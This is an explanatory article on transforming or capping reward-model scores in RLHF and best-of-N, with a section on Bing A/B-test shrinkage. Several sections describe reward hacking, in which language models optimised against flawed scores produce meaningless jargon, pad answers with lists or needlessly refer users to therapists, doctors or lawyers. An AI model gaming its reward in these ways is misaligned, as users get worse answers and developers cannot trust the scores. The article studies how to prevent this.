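# When discounting high reward model scores is not justified

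## What it means to discount a high reward model score

A reward model is a program that reads an AI system's output, most often a chatbot's answer to a prompt, and returns a single number rating its quality. Developers use these scores where human judgement would be too slow or expensive, above all to grade a language model's answers during training. The score is only a stand-in for the output's true value, so some poor outputs get high scores, and any process that pushes hard for high scores tends to find them. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up but the true value does not.

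Discounting high scores, a popular defence, means transforming the scale so that an extra point near the top counts for less than one lower down. The extreme form is a cap, above which further points count for nothing. Discounting has worked in some experiments with chatbots, but it can also have no effect or cause a developer to lose the best outputs, so each use needs a reason that fits the score in question.

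A reward model gives an output the score S = V + X, where V is the output's true value for the purpose at hand and X is the error.

### Where the scores come from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual RLHF recipe in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. The preferences are mostly comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is usually also a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole answer.

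To get from comparisons to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a beats b) = σ(S_a − S_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If answer a scores one point higher than the other answer, there is a 73% chance that a person prefers a. The chance rises to 88% at two points and 99% at about 4.6 points. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(S_chosen − S_rejected) over the data.

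The formula uses only differences between scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding the same constant to all the scores for a given prompt does not change the fit, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. Near the top of the scale, the same difference in score also corresponds to a smaller change in the chance of beating a reference answer. Raising that chance from 99% to 99.9% takes 2.3 points, as many as raising it from 50% to 91%.

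Reward models can make frequent errors. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that agreed with the recorded preference in about 70% of test pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

### What developers do with them

The main use is training. The developer looks for the model that maximises

average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

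The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved: take the outputs that the trained model now produces, ask how many times more probable each has become since the start, and average the logarithms. The number β sets the price of moving. Lambert derives the best possible solution, in which the probability of an output is proportional to

(its starting probability) × e^(S/β)

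At the optimum of KL-regularized training, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an output's relative odds by e^(1/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. That factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. It is the same whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 10 and 9. A discount makes a lead between high scores count for less than the same lead between low scores. Real training runs may stop short of this optimum, but they move the model toward it.

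The other use, best-of-N, needs no training. A program samples N outputs to one prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one.

### Three formulas

Most discounts in the literature are close relatives of these:

- hard cap: f(s) = min(s, c)
- sigmoid: f(s) = σ(s − s_ref)
- log-sigmoid: f(s) = log σ(s − s_ref)

Here s_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Both sigmoid formulas include it because the zero of a Bradley-Terry scale is arbitrary. Without it, the curve would bend at a different, meaningless point for each prompt. Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal as the reference when they trained for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. Fu and colleagues sampled one or more answers from the starting model.

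With the reference at 0 and the cap at 5, the transformations do this:

| Raw score | Hard cap | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |

Raising the score from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 on the sigmoid scale, while raising it from 6 to 8 adds 0.002. The log-sigmoid is close to a straight line well below the reference, so training still strongly rewards improving very bad answers. The sigmoid flattens there too, so strictly speaking it is a discount only above the reference. A convex transformation, such as e^s, instead makes gains at high scores count for more.

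### Why discount at all

People give three reasons for discounting a high reward model score, often in the same paragraph. They are worth considering separately because any one of them can fail while the others hold.

The error argument is that high scores contain more error than low ones. Fu and colleagues converted scores into the reward model's implied probability that an answer beats the reference, and compared it with the verdicts of a separate AI judge. The probability tracked the verdicts up to about 0.8 and less closely above that. Where this happens, an increase from 0.9 to 0.99 is mostly noise. But the result covers only one kind of score under one kind of optimization pressure, and a different measure could be most reliable at its highest scores.

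The worth argument applies even if the scores are perfect. Suppose two answers beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that with β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the relative odds of the second answer by 10, although a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two. With log-sigmoid scores the factor is 1.01. This argument is persuasive when a good-enough answer will do, but much less so when someone wants the best result that exists and has no use for the second best.

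One argument for discounting high scores is that it makes training more stable. PPO, a standard training algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network, called the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come, and it updates the language model according to how the actual reward compares with the prediction. Very large rewards are harder for the critic to predict, and its errors affect the updates. Fu and colleagues prove that if every reward is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the variance of the total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which the algorithm down-weights later rewards. They set γ to 0.999, which makes the bound a million, so the theorem alone is weak evidence that bounding rewards helps. Their training curves are better evidence, since the critic's loss was visibly steadier with bounded rewards. But stability alone is a weak reason to discount high scores.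 Dividing every score and β by ten also makes the rewards small, and it leaves a point at the top worth as much as a point anywhere else. Algorithms without a critic don't have the prediction problem at all.

In practice, researchers combine these reasons. Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of what counts as a good answer, which is closest to the worth argument, but they also credit it with reducing reward hacking. When a discount improves a training run, we can't tell from the improvement alone which reason explains it.

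### A test for the error argument

The posterior mean, written E[V | S = s], is the average true value of all outputs that receive a score of s. It is the best estimate of an output's value for someone who sees only the score. The error argument justifies a discount only if the posterior mean flattens as the score rises, so that going from 8 to 9 adds less true value on average than going from 2 to 3.

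Noise in the scores does not by itself justify discounting the high ones. Suppose the posterior mean of V rises by half a point for every point of score across the whole range, as it can when both V and X are normally distributed. Then every difference between scores is twice the difference in posterior mean. Halving all the scores, or equivalently doubling β, corrects this without treating high scores differently. The posterior mean may also rise faster at high scores, in which case the right transformation is convex.

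The average must cover the outputs the system will encounter. Training changes those outputs, sometimes drastically, so a score that was reliable for the starting model's answers may be much less reliable for answers produced after thousands of updates.

How much to discount a high score depends largely on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution (the bell curve) is light-tailed. Its chance of producing a value more than 5 standard deviations above the mean is about one in 3.5 million, and for 10 standard deviations it is about one in 10^23. The Pareto distribution, which economists use to model large fortunes, is heavy-tailed. With exponent 3, doubling the threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by 8, no matter how high the threshold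 is.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows how the error distribution affects what an extreme score implies about V, when V has an upper limit and the error is independent of V. With Gaussian error, a huge error is so improbable that a high value becomes the likelier explanation of a high score, and the posterior mean rises towards the upper limit. With Pareto error, huge errors are common enough that an extreme score carries almost no information, and the posterior mean falls back to the average of all outputs. The Gaussian result depends on independence, because even Gaussian error can make the highest-scoring outputs worse than a random pick if the errors are widest for the worst outputs. The upper limit also matters, because a posterior mean that approaches it has to flatten whatever the error distribution.

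### Where a discount changes nothing

Most discounts, such as applying a sigmoid to the scores, don't change which answer best-of-N selects. If the discount f is strictly increasing, then f(S_a) is greater than f(S_b) exactly when S_a is greater than S_b, so the candidate that ranked first before the discount still ranks first after it. Gui and colleagues note that best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

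The sigmoid does no harm there, but it also doesn't help when the highest scorers really are worse than the ones just below them. Fixing that requires changing the ranking or the amount of searching, for example by using a smaller N. The hard cap is a partial exception because it is not strictly increasing. In the table above, it gives 5 to the answers that scored 6 and 8, so the program has to break the tie, perhaps at random.

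Discounting high scores does affect the outcome when selection is partly random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines a method that picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(S/λ), where S is its score. A small λ makes this close to ordinary best-of-N, and a large one makes it close to a uniform random draw. With λ at 1 and three candidates scoring 2, 4 and 6, the top one wins 87% of the time. If the scores are first put through the sigmoid, it wins 35% of the time, barely more than the one in three expected by chance. In tests on models that control robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that soft selection from 75 candidates helped modestly against overestimated scores, but very soft selection lost most of the benefit of selecting at all.

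Such transformations matter again when a developer adds several scores together. Wang and colleagues give an example with one score for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Answer A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each. Answer B has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, 4.39, because B's high score makes up for its low one. If the 99% rises to 99.5%, B has the higher raw total. A still has the higher log-sigmoid total, since adding log-sigmoid scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities, and 0.90 × 0.90 is far more than 0.45 × 0.995. So a transformation that doesn't change best-of-N's choice with one score can reverse it with two. The reason for preferring A here is that its answer is more balanced, which has nothing to do with errors in high scores.

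### Training on groups of answers

In training, the effect of a discount depends on the algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without the critic. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares them with one another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for an answer's advantage, the number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

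advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

This is group standardisation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares it with variants, including Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

Standardising scores within a group already does part of what a discount does. Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by ten, doesn't change any answer's advantage. If seven answers out of eight tie and the eighth scores higher, its advantage is 2.65 whether it leads by one point or by a hundred. This removes most of the stability argument for discounting.

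The sigmoid's curve still affects the advantages after normalization. Four answers with raw scores of 0, 2, 4 and 8 get advantages of −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52. After a sigmoid with its reference at 0, they get −1.69, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.79. Training now encourages the answer that scored 2 instead of discouraging it, and the 8's lead over the 4 almost disappears. But when every answer in a group is already far above the reference, dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the differences that the sigmoid shrank. Two answers scoring 6 and 8 get advantages of −1 and +1 with or without the sigmoid. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so the sigmoid leaves the two answers only 0.002 apart and they barely change the model.

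## Language model training with capped scores: a case where discounting helped

Discounting has worked best in ordinary RLHF, where a language model trains for thousands of steps against a reward model that makes frequent mistakes. In one experiment, training on raw scores ruined the model, while training on a sigmoid of those scores made it better than it was before training. This is strong evidence that discounting can help, but weaker evidence that high scores deserve less trust, because such transformations also change how strongly training optimizes for reward overall.

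### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from a yes-or-no definition of quality. An answer is good if a person would prefer it to the reference answer, which under the Bradley-Terry formula has probability σ(S − s_ref). Their ideal trained model writes what the starting model would write if someone threw away every answer that wasn't good. By Bayes' rule, that model produces each output with a probability proportional to

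(its starting probability) × P(good)

Wang and colleagues raise P(good) to the power 1/β, so that a developer can choose how strongly to favour good answers. Training with a KL penalty has its optimum where each answer's probability is proportional to (starting probability) × e^(reward/β). The factor e^(reward/β) equals P(good)^(1/β) when the reward is log P(good), which is log σ(S − s_ref).

This reward directs training toward improving weak answers. Raising an answer's chance of being good from 5% to 10% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 100%, because both double it, and an answer already at 99% can gain almost nothing more. But the flattening comes from defining "good" as beating a reference, which the developer picks. If almost no answer can beat the reference, nearly all scores fall on the straight part of the curve and the discount disappears.

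The same reasoning justifies adding log-sigmoid scores when a good answer must be both helpful and harmless. If the two judgements are independent for any given prompt and answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer passes both, so training rewards the logical "and" of the two criteria.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model for 20,000 steps, with reward models of only 220 million parameters. The preference data came from Anthropic's collections on helpfulness and harmlessness. They repeated the training with many values of β and compared models at equal KL distances from the starting model. This control matters because a discount also makes the rewards smaller, so at the same β the discounted run stays closer to the starting model and has less opportunity to go wrong. The log-sigmoid models had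 the higher win rate at every distance, according to both a larger reward model not used in training and a language model that compared pairs of answers.

Models trained on raw scores also formatted more answers as lists and more often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The reward models scored both habits too highly, and log-sigmoid training greatly reduced them.

The transformation helped only with both of its parts. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, as theory predicts, because a constant shift for each prompt does not change the optimum. Applying the curve alone did worse than using raw scores.

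For the combined goal of helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues also tried best-of-N with up to 191 samples. Adding log-sigmoid scores beat the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in this test and in training runs that stayed close to the starting model. There was little reward hacking in either setting, so they attribute the gain to the logical "and". The log-sigmoid's advantage was much larger in runs that moved further from the starting model, where reward hacking became a problem.

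### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues propose a method called Preference as Reward, or PAR, which uses the sigmoid itself:

reward = average of σ(S − s_ref) over several reference answers

PAR uses ten reference answers per prompt by default, though one worked about as well in experiments. Its design principles are that the reward should have an upper and a lower bound, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. The starting model writes the reference answers, so when training begins, most scores lie near the reference, where the sigmoid is steepest.

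The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to get the starting model. They then trained it with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples, with β at 0.005. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, compared answers after PPO with the starting model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions. The length-controlled win rate from this comparison corrects for judges' tendency to favour long answers. DeepSeek-V3 also graded answers from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations.

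| Training reward | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipping to a moving window | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Standardising by running mean and deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Weight-averaged reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

A win rate of 0.1% means the model had stopped working. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, a model trained on raw scores strung together technical and aerospace-sounding words that meant almost nothing. Two other methods, which changed how the reward model was trained, also scored 0.0%.

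### How much of the gain comes from the curve

Flattening the top of the scale doesn't fully explain the results in the table. Min-max rescaling came within four points of PAR without discounting high scores. It subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, which at any given moment is a straight line. Clipping failed even though it makes the top of the scale completely flat.

Clipping failed because the cap rose with the model's scores. The method cut off scores more than one standard deviation from the running mean, so as the model learned to get higher scores, the mean rose and the model could always gain more reward. Fixed caps, such as min(S, 5), did reduce reward hacking in a separate test by Fu and colleagues. The 0.0% in the table is therefore evidence against a cap that moves with the model's scores, but we can infer little from it about fixed caps.

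Min-max rescaling's success probably has to do with the KL penalty, since shrinking all the scores has the same effect as raising β. If the scores ranged over 20 points, rescaling would make a β of 0.005 act like 0.1. Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw scores lowered the final score but improved the win rate, so a stronger penalty by itself helps in this setting.

This would also explain why standardising failed, even though it is a linear transformation too. Standardising divides scores by their standard deviation, while min-max rescaling divides them by their range, which is typically about eight standard deviations in 33,000 draws from a normal distribution. Min-max rescaling would therefore strengthen the KL penalty about eight times as much. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

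PAR strengthens the penalty too. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so PAR shrinks every difference between scores at least fourfold, at the bottom of the scale as well as the top. The log-sigmoid shrinks them less. It is about as steep as the sigmoid well above the reference, but twice as steep at the reference, and its slope approaches 1 far below it. In this experiment the log-sigmoid also had a higher reference, the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, so it started to flatten at a higher score. The win rate of the model trained with it declined during training while its raw scores kept rising, but the model avoided a total collapse, and its MT-Bench grade was above the starting model's. Its answers were about 70% longer than the starting model's, which explains part of its poor length-controlled result.

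The table has no row for raw scores with a larger β, so we can't separate the effect of discounting high scores from that of a stronger KL penalty. Averaging the weights of five reward models raised the win rate to 60.7% by making the scores more reliable, without changing the shape of the scale.

Some evidence does favour the curve. When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second epoch, the win rates of min-max rescaling and weight averaging fell, while PAR's stayed high. This is consistent with the error argument, because a method that never flattens keeps rewarding the model for higher scores. The comparisons by Wang and colleagues at equal KL distance also support the curve, and their results are harder to attribute to a stronger penalty.

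The shape of the curve matters as well as its bounds. Fu and colleagues tried a sigmoid with the same bounds as PAR but shifted to the right, so that it is nearly flat at the beginning of training and then rises steeply. The model trained with it learned slowly at first and ended up reward hacking.

### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with raw scores on four base models, using Anthropic's helpfulness data and a different judge, GPT-5-nano. Besides PPO, they used A2C, an older algorithm that also has a critic, and GRPO, which has no critic. The percentages below are win rates against the starting model.

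| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declined slowly; PAR kept improving | Raw fell to 40%; PAR about 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw fell to zero; PAR stable | Raw fell to zero; PAR improved modestly | Both declined slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapsed; PAR stayed above 60% | Both stable | Raw ended at 52%, PAR at 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improved gradually | Both stable, little improvement | Raw ended at 84%, PAR at 81% |

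PAR prevented every outright collapse in these tests, but it usually made little difference where raw scores caused no collapse. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that Qwen3-4B-Base was less sensitive because its developers had already trained it to reason.

The fourth algorithm, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains directly on the preference pairs without a reward model, so it has no scores to discount. On Llama3.1-8B it reached a win rate of about 74%, well above what GRPO achieved with PAR. On Gemma2-2B, PPO with PAR did better than DPO. For this kind of dialogue data, a developer worried about errors at high scores may do as well with a method that doesn't train against scores.

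Most of these results depend on language models as judges, which can share errors with the reward model. As a check, two of the researchers rated 200 pairs of answers from the PAR run on Gemma2-2B. They preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5-nano. This agreement is some evidence that the average win rate is accurate, but both raters had worked on the method and they checked only one run.

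### Bounded rewards and stable training

Researchers limited rewards to stabilize training long before anyone did so to guard against errors in a reward model. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a program that learned to play seven video games with very different scoring systems. During training, every positive reward became 1 and every negative reward became −1. This limited the size of the error signals and let one learning rate work for all the games. The paper acknowledges that the program could not distinguish large rewards from small ones as a result. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) gives the example of rewards of 1 and 1000, which look the same to the agent after clipping.

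The cap on game scores was there to help the learning algorithm, not because anyone thought the high scores were wrong, and a different algorithm could do without it. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced Pop-Art, which rescales the values that the network has to predict and leaves the rewards unchanged. Across 57 Atari games, the typical size of the updates varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping or Pop-Art. Clipping reduced this to a factor of almost 10,000, while Pop-Art with the full rewards reduced it to less than 100. Some games did go worse with unclipped rewards, because removing the cap changes the problem that the program is solving.

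RLHF developers have taken opposite steps to stabilise training. Meta's report on its chatbot models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes undoing the sigmoid on the reward model's output and then standardising the result, partly for this reason. PAR applies a sigmoid for the same purpose. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested combinations of scaling, normalising and clipping in PPO and found that some interfere with one another. Only two of the configurations it tested converged, and it advises against mixing such modifications. Whether a bound stabilises training seems to depend a good deal on what else the algorithm does to the rewards.

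Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on the critic, which predicts large rewards poorly and so causes overly aggressive updates. If they are right, PAR should help less under GRPO, which has no critic, and it generally did help less there.

But GRPO's group standardisation could produce the same result. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, explain that a bound is meant to weaken updates as scores approach a target, and that group standardisation removes this weakening. PAR may have had a smaller effect under GRPO because GRPO undid part of it. The Llama3.1-8B result is also hard to explain by the critic alone, since PAR finished ten points ahead under GRPO and made no clear difference under A2C.

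A better test would use a discount with neither a critic nor group standardisation. Weng and colleagues come close with a video generator that they trained to produce Japanese-style animation. Their reward is

η × log σ((S − T) / η)

where T is a target score and η sets the width of the bend. With η at 1 this is the log-sigmoid. They took T from the 75th percentile of scores on real animation, and they trained the generator by passing the reward's gradient straight back through it. Compared with raw scores, the discount lowered the measured strength of the animation style slightly, from 69.5 to 68.7. It raised one overall measure of video quality from 3.91 to 4.00 and another from 0.577 to 0.589. These are modest gains, but no critic was involved, so stabilising a critic can't be the only way that a discount helps.

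A sigmoid can also slow learning. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained video generators to produce more realistic motion, using a reward model that learned to tell real videos from generated ones. They clipped the raw scores to a fixed range instead of applying a sigmoid, because the sigmoid flattened out and left too little learning signal, particularly when the reward model was confident. Their algorithm subtracts an average score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't scale the flattened differences back up. The sigmoid is also flat at very low scores, which a confident reward model will often give to generated videos. Some of the lost signal may therefore have come from low scores, where the log-sigmoid would have stayed steep.

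### When the result applies

The collapse under raw scores happened in demanding conditions. The reward model in the main PAR experiment had about 2 billion parameters, had trained for a single epoch, and picked the wrong answer in about 30% of test pairs. The language model then trained against it on tens of thousands of examples, with only a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005). At that setting, a one-point lead in raw score multiplies an answer's relative odds at the optimum by e^200. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, raw scores would favour the second by a factor of e^460, while PAR would favour it by a factor of about 6. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but the size of these factors helps explain why errors at high scores did so much damage.

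Training on raw scores still led to collapse in the later tests, which used larger reward models. Each reward model started from the same base model as the language model it graded, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and trained for only one epoch. A discount would help less with a more accurate reward model or a much stronger KL penalty.

A developer can also stop training early. Fu and colleagues report that PAR has only a limited effect on peak performance, meaning the win rate of the best version saved during a run. Its main advantage is that the model stays near its peak for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. PAR's reward also levels off during this period, which the developer can use as a signal to stop without repeated outside evaluations. This helps in practice, but much less than the gap between 0.1% and 70.8% suggests, because a developer who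 was watching the win rate would not have kept the ruined model.

Neither paper measured whether discounting reduced the quality of the strongest answers. Wang and colleagues mostly counted how often an answer passed a threshold or won a comparison, which gives an outstanding answer no more credit than a slightly better one. They found that log-sigmoid training produced fewer answers with very high scores, and they interpret this as less reward hacking. Their larger reward model supports that interpretation, since it also gave high scores to more of the remaining high-scoring answers. But it was trained on the same preference data, and the comparison doesn't show whether some excellent answers were lost along with the bad ones. That loss is the main drawback of a cap when the reward model ranks the best answers correctly.

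The PAR experiments also don't show whether capping scores made the best few answers worse, because win rates against the starting model and average grades could both rise even if it did. The only hint of harm comes from the GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base, where training on raw scores caused no lasting reward hacking and finished three points ahead of PAR. With 256 test prompts, a difference that small could easily be chance.

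## Product experiments at Bing: when the largest results need the least correction

Whether a discount loses excellent results depends on how common they are, which the chatbot experiments didn't measure. Internet companies have better data about changes to their own products, from thousands of A/B tests in which randomly chosen users get the changed version while others keep the old one. The difference between the two groups is the change's score, which is its true effect plus some luck in who landed in which group. Researchers used such scores from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to estimate how the true effects are distributed, and found that the largest scores needed the least correction.

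### Which changes to launch

*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes a firm that tests many ideas and has to choose which to launch. V is the true effect of a change, S is the measured effect and X is the error. The error is close to normally distributed because each result is a difference between averages over a large number of users. The firm can estimate the error's standard deviation (the standard error) from the variation between users.

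Many firms launch any change whose gain is statistically significant at the 5% level. The best policy is to launch a change when its posterior mean, E[V | S = s], is higher than the cost of launching it. So the firm needs to know how the posterior mean rises with the score. This relationship also determines whether a discount is justified.

### Calculating the posterior mean

Let g(v) be the density of true effects among all the ideas the firm tests, which statisticians call the prior. Let φ be the density of the error, with variance σ². A score of s can come from any true effect v combined with an error of s − v, so the density of scores is

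m(s) = ∫ g(v) φ(s − v) dv

By Bayes' rule, each possible v gets a weight proportional to g(v) φ(s − v). The posterior mean is the weighted average:

E[V | S = s] = ∫ v g(v) φ(s − v) dv / m(s)

When the error is normal with mean zero, this simplifies. The derivative of φ(s − v) with respect to s is φ(s − v) × (v − s)/σ². Differentiating m(s) therefore gives

m′(s) = m(s) × (E[V | S = s] − s) / σ²

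and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

E[V | S = s] = s + σ² × (slope of log m at s)

According to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), the statistician Herbert Robbins first reported Tweedie's formula in 1956. The formula does not include g, the distribution of the true values, so anyone with enough scores can estimate their density and apply the correction without knowing g. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains that geneticists use the formula for the same reason, to correct the estimated effects of large numbers of genetic variants.

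High scores usually become rarer as they rise, so the slope is negative and the correction is downward. Its size depends on how quickly they become rarer:

- If the scores are normal, log m is a downward parabola. Its slope steepens in proportion to the distance from the mean, so higher scores need larger corrections.
- If the density falls exponentially, the slope is constant and every high score loses the same amount.
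- If the density falls like a power of s, say s^−(α+1), the slope is −(α+1)/s. The correction shrinks towards zero as the score rises.

Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows that the posterior mean rises with the score at a rate of Var(V | S = s)/σ². This rate is never negative, so with normal error a higher score never means a lower expected value, whatever the distribution of true values, though the increase can be small.

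### Normal true effects and uniform shrinkage

Suppose the true effects are also normal, with mean zero and variance τ². The posterior mean is then a straight line:

E[V | S = s] = s × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Azevedo and colleagues give standard deviations that roughly match Bing, 0.0182 for the true effects and 0.0224 for the error, in percentage points of improvement in a key metric. True effects therefore account for about 40% of the variance in measured gains, and every measured gain should lose about 60% of its size. Because this percentage is the same for all gains, it gives no reason to discount large ones more heavily than small ones.

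Uniform shrinkage can be badly wrong about an exceptional case. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) revisits a dataset of 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had the best batting average after 45 attempts, 0.400, while the group averaged 0.265. The standard method, with a normal prior, predicted that he would hit 0.290 for the rest of the season. He hit 0.346, so the corrected score missed by about as much as the uncorrected one.

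Pericchi and Perez compare the normal prior with two others that make exceptional players more likely. With a double-exponential prior, the correction levels off as a player's score moves away from the group. With a Cauchy prior, which has power-law tails, the correction eventually shrinks towards zero. For sensible choices of the prior, both had lower total squared error than the standard method. But 18 players are too few to tell how common true exceptions are. The three players ranked just below Clemente had early averages of 0.378, 0.356 and 0.333, which fell to 0.298, 0.276 and 0.222. Leaving all high early averages uncorrected would have worked well for Clemente but poorly for these three.

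### The distribution of true effects at Bing

*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,466 experiments at Bing, with an average of about 19 million users each. The main metric was the success rate, the proportion of searches in which users found what they wanted. Most changes barely affected it. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036 percentage points, but the largest was a gain of 1.525%, 24 standard deviations from the mean. Practitioners valued a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

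The true effects are unobserved, but their distribution can be inferred from the scores because the distribution of the error is known. Each score is the true effect plus normally distributed noise, and each experiment provides an estimate of how large that noise is. Azevedo and colleagues assumed that the true effects follow a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped with power-law tails. They chose the centre, width and tail exponent (the "degrees of freedom") that made the observed results most probable.

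The estimated exponent was 1.15 in the 2018 analysis, and the 2019 paper uses 1.31. At 1.31, doubling a high threshold makes an effect only about 2.5 times less likely to exceed it. The width of the fitted distribution is 0.0030, much less than the standard error of 0.0224, so a typical change has an effect far too small for its test to detect.

The table shows the true gain to expect from a measured gain under three combinations of true effects and error. Gains are in percentage points, and the standard error in the first column is 0.0224.

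| Measured gain, in standard errors | Measured gain | Normal effects, normal error | Student-t effects, normal error (Bing) | Normal effects, Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| 2.39 | 0.054 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| 3.61 | 0.081 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.157 | 0.062 | 0.149 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.224 | 0.088 | 0.219 | 0.005 |

The first three values in the Bing column come from Azevedo and colleagues, and the rest follow from the formulas above. At Bing, a result of 2.39 standard errors has an expected true value of 0.01, and one of 3.61 has an expected true value of 0.05. The second measured gain is 1.5 times as large as the first, but its expected true value is five times as large. Discounting high scores here would be the wrong correction, because the posterior mean rises faster at 3 standard errors than at 1.

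The curve is fairly flat at low scores, rises steeply in the middle and then approaches the line where the expected value equals the score, so it is not convex throughout. At 10 standard errors, the correction is only about 2% of the measured gain. Beyond that, each additional point of score raises the expected true value by almost exactly one point, several times as much as at low scores.

Suppose 95% of changes do nothing, and the effects of the other 5% are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of five standard errors. A score of 2 standard errors is probably noise, and the posterior mean of the effect is only 0.13 standard errors. A score of 4 probably comes from a change that has an effect, and the posterior mean is 3.7. Doubling the score multiplies the expected effect by nearly 30, mostly because the change is now much more likely to be one of the 5% that do something.

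The mixture also shows that the curve can bend upward without power-law tails when most changes have small effects and a few have large ones. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (Pananos, 2026) puts this to practical use. The analytics company Datadog assumes by default that true effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, but Pananos saw effects of around 20% too often for that assumption to fit. He simulated 2,000 tests with a mixture of effects and fitted a combination of four normal distributions, which produced a curve with roughly the same shape as Bing's.

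At Meta, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, built a correction with the same behaviour. If s is the measured effect, σ² the error variance and τ a measure of how much true effects vary, the method reduces the size of s by

4σ²|s| / (s² + τ + 4σ²)

With σ² and τ both equal to 1, the method subtracts 0.89 from a result of 2 and 0.38 from a result of 10. Uniform shrinkage would subtract 1 and 5. In simulations and on Meta's experiments, the method reduced bias more than the alternatives tested, including uniform shrinkage.

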